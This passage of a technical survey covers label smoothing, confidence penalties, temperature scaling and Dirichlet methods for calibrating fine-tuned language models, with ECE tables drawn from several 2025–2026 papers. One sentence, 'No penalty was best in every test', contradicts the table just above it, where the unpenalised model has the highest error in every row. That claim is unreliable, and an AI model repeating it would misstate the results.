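Smoothing lowered ECE in every row and changed accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points. ECE also fell on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the best ending to a passage, and on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The HellaSwag figures for Mistral and Gemma after Alpaca training are identical, which suggests a copying error. However, the experiments compare smoothing only with one-hot training. They do not show whether temperature scaling would have worked as well, or whether log loss improved.

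The paper starts its explanation from a theoretical bound that links calibration on new data to the diversity of a model's hidden features, which fine-tuning can reduce. It then uses Zhang and Sabuncu's MAP derivation to argue that smoothing makes these features more diverse. This last step is weak because it relies on a result about MAP clustering in a Gaussian mixture model, which is a different problem. The argument also does not explain why smoothing would do better than ordinary cross-entropy, since that is also MAP estimation, with a flat prior.

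### Large vocabularies and small hidden layers

Smoothing clearly helped the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters but helped the 3 billion and 1 billion parameter models much less. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* attributes this to a limit on how confident a small model can become.

The last layer multiplies D hidden activations by a matrix to produce one logit for each of the V tokens. If no activation is larger than σₕ, and the matrix stretches a vector by at most a factor of σ_C, the length of the logit vector cannot exceed

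R = σ_C σₕ √D

The most confident prediction within this limit has one high logit and equal low logits for all the other tokens. Its top probability is

1 / (1 + (V − 1) exp(−R √(V/(V − 1))))

The table uses an illustrative value of 20 for R at a hidden size of 4,096, which makes R 14.1 at a hidden size of 2,048.

| Vocabulary | Highest probability, D = 4,096 | Highest probability, D = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
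| 32,000 | 0.9999 | 0.977 |
| 128,000 | 0.9997 | 0.915 |
| 256,000 | 0.9995 | 0.844 |

A small model with a large vocabulary may therefore have little overconfidence for smoothing to correct. But the limit applies to confidence over the whole vocabulary, while the experiments measure confidence among a few options. Even when R is 14.1, the logit for one of four letters can exceed the logits for the other three by 16.3, which is enough for near certainty among the four.

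Gemma 2 2B also fits this theory poorly. It has a vocabulary of 256,000 and a hidden size of only 2,304, yet smoothing lowered its ECE more than that of any other model in the table. The paper attributes this to soft-capping, which squeezes Gemma 2's logits into a fixed range, and argues that it lets small models become more confident. But soft-capping makes the logits smaller, so by the paper's own formula it should lower the highest possible confidence. The weaker benefit in small Llama models is a useful observation, but its cause is still uncertain.

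### Computing the smoothed loss with less memory

Large vocabularies also make smoothing expensive. A batch of 8,192 tokens with a vocabulary of 256,000 has about 2.1 billion logits. The smoothed loss for one token is

ln Σₖ exp(zₖ) − (1 − ε) z_y − (ε/K) Σₖ zₖ

Existing memory-saving programs calculate the one-hot loss without storing all the logits, but they often leave out the last sum. Huang, Lu and Zeng's program processes the logits in small blocks on the GPU, adding each block's contribution to all three terms. For this batch, computing the loss and its gradients used 1,164 MB and took 72.9 milliseconds. Standard PyTorch used 28,000 MB and took 104.9 milliseconds, while a compiled version used 16,000 MB and took 62.3 milliseconds.

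Without soft-capping, the last sum is even easier to compute. The average logit is the product of the hidden activations and the average of the token vectors in the last layer, so computing it takes only one extra product per token.

### Calibration in other languages

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tested whether smoothing also helps in languages that are scarce or absent in the instruction data. They used translated exam questions in 42 languages (GlobalMMLU, with four options per question) and 29 languages (MMLU-ProX, with up to ten). They calculated the perplexity of each candidate answer and normalised these values into probabilities, so confidence is again relative to the listed answers. The table shows ECE on GlobalMMLU.

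| Model | Base model | OpenHermes, ε = 0 | OpenHermes, ε = 0.1 | Tulu 3, ε = 0 | Tulu 3, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.185 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.073 | 0.038 |

Smoothing undid most of the damage from instruction tuning. In Yoruba, which the instruction data did not include, tuning raised confidence but not accuracy, and smoothing reduced this effect.

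Smoothing also lowered ECE in all six comparisons on MMLU-ProX, but in one case only from 0.159 to 0.153. Instruction tuning did not always harm calibration on this benchmark. Mistral's base model had an ECE of 0.150, and the two versions tuned without smoothing had lower ECEs of 0.132 and 0.129.

### Training on what a model already knows

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, studied how a language model's existing knowledge affects its calibration during fine-tuning. They sorted science questions into those Llama 3 8B reliably answered correctly and those it never answered correctly, then fine-tuned the model on six mixtures of equal size. The more known questions a mixture contained, the worse the model's calibration became. On known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 training steps while confidence kept rising, whereas on unknown questions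 accuracy and confidence rose together.

Removing a quarter of the known questions improved calibration on one data set but worsened it on another. Wang, Shi and colleagues therefore kept all the questions and added a penalty only to examples with a low loss, which the model probably already knew. They tested this with label smoothing, margin-based smoothing and the confidence penalty. The table shows ECE in percent for Llama 3 8B, with the probability of the first output token as the confidence.

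| Test | No penalty | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | Margin-based smoothing | Confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 11.2 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 16.5 | 12.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| WinoGrande, small | 20.5 | 15.4 | 8.9 | 9.4 | 7.0 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 14.8 | 11.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| BoolQ | 9.5 | 7.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 7.7 |

Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. But penalising every example reduced accuracy, apparently because the penalty interfered with learning new facts. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes a loss that raises entropy only where the predicted token is wrong. This loss is used to tune temperatures or similar settings after training, without changing the model's weights.

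No penalty was best in every test. When the model trained on OpenBookQA answered questions from six other sources, the confidence penalty had the lowest ECE on five of them. But it was very sensitive to its weight, c. On ARC-Challenge, ECE was 7.2% at c = 0.1 but between 15.4% and 15.9% at 0.05, 0.075 and 0.125, all worse than temperature scaling. Meister and colleagues had found the confidence penalty easier to tune in translation.

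The comparison probably understates what temperature scaling can do. On OpenBookQA it cut ECE only from 11.2% to 9.9%, even though the temperature was fitted on held-out questions from the same data set. A well-fitted temperature usually removes much more of a consistent error like this.

For longer answers, Wang, Shi and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities as confidence. Neither this mean nor the probability of the exact sequence is the probability that the answer is true. For ten tokens with probability 0.9 each, the mean is 0.9 and the probability of the sequence is about 0.35.

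### Entropy penalties in 2026

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) compared several methods on four chat models. Its confidence penalty had a fixed weight, tuned for each model. The table shows ECE on multiple-choice questions, first when the methods were fitted on similar questions, then when fine-tuning used general instructions.

| Model | Temperature, similar data | Smoothing, similar data | Penalty, similar data | Original model | Temperature, different data | Penalty, different data |
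|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.022 | 0.050 | 0.213 | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.143 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.029 | 0.065 | 0.247 | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.048 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.059 | 0.051 | 0.236 | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.139 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.056 | 0.190 | 0.273 | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.210 |

With similar data, temperature scaling was best on three models. The models fine-tuned with the penalty gained 7 to 10 points of accuracy but were badly calibrated. With different data, the penalty beat temperature scaling on three models, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 44.2%. Jin and colleagues' own method learns a separate scale and shift for each token. It chooses them to raise entropy on held-out inputs while the model keeps fitting its training data. With different data, this method had the lowest ECE on three of the four models.

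They also measured confidence in whole answers by sampling several answers to each question, grouping those with the same meaning, and using each group's share of the samples as its confidence. After training on one set of trivia questions and testing on another, the average calibration error was 0.085 for the original models, 0.102 with the confidence penalty and 0.646 with label smoothing. The smoothed Vicuna model scored 1.0, which means it was fully confident in answers that were all wrong. Jin and colleagues call this a collapse, and it looks more like a failed training run than a normal effect of smoothing. It is a reason for caution, but it is weak evidence about how well-tuned smoothing affects free-form answers.

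An entropy bonus also did little to improve mathematical reasoning. In *Learning While Staying Curious*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 46,000 worked solutions. The bonus lowered average accuracy from 48.5% to 48.1% on mathematics and from 51.3% to 50.4% on other subjects. Applying it only to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy raised accuracy on other subjects to 52.3%, which is evidence against treating every token alike. They explain that words such as "wait" can open new lines of reasoning, while names and numbers need to stay fixed.

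They also found that training became unstable at weights of 0.08 or more. The fitted logit gap is 1/(c p_y), which may explain why the usable range is narrow. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the fitted probability of a memorised token is 0.993 at c = 0.06, 0.90 at 0.08 and 0.77 at 0.1.

Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, reversed the sign of the confidence penalty, so that it penalised high entropy. They considered problems with several correct solutions, of which the training data show only one. Suppose the first two of three answers are correct. One model always gives the answers probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 0). Another gives 5/8 to whichever correct answer appeared in training, 1/8 to the other and 1/4 to the wrong answer. The second model has the lower cross-entropy loss, 0.470 against 0.693. The first has the lower entropy, 0.693 against 0.900,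 so an entropy penalty with a weight above 1.08 gives it the lower total loss. Label smoothing would make the first model's loss infinite because the model gives one answer zero probability.

In their experiments, accuracy rose from 49.1% to 58.2% on school mathematics problems, from 52.7% to 57.1% on short programming tasks and from 42.0% to 47.2% on competition mathematics. The gains largely disappeared when the training data contained only final answers, which supports the explanation. These results concern accuracy, so more confident training may still have made calibration worse.

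### Dirichlet distributions and whole answers

No 2026 experiment appears to have fine-tuned a language model with an explicit Dirichlet prior on its next-token probabilities and compared it with label smoothing or a confidence penalty. The closest work uses Dirichlet distributions after training. *Evidential Transformation Network* (Chun, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module that rescales a trained model's logits separately for each input and turns them into Dirichlet parameters. The paper reports better uncertainty estimates on question answering without a loss of accuracy. The researchers choose the concentration of the module's target distributions, so Shen and colleagues' objection to such spreads applies here too.

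*DirEAG* (2026) instead places a Dirichlet distribution over a model's candidate answers to a mathematics problem, with an extra outcome for when all of them are wrong. The probability of the selected answer still needs a second correction, fitted on held-out problems, to match how often such answers are right.

Fine-tuning can also train answer confidence directly. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, fine-tuned the confidence in a model's next-token distribution to match how often its whole answer was correct, given the available evidence. They derived the training target from the model's own success rate, which varies with the question and the evidence. The fine-tuning reduced the Brier score by up to 60% on medical diagnosis and questions that require several facts.
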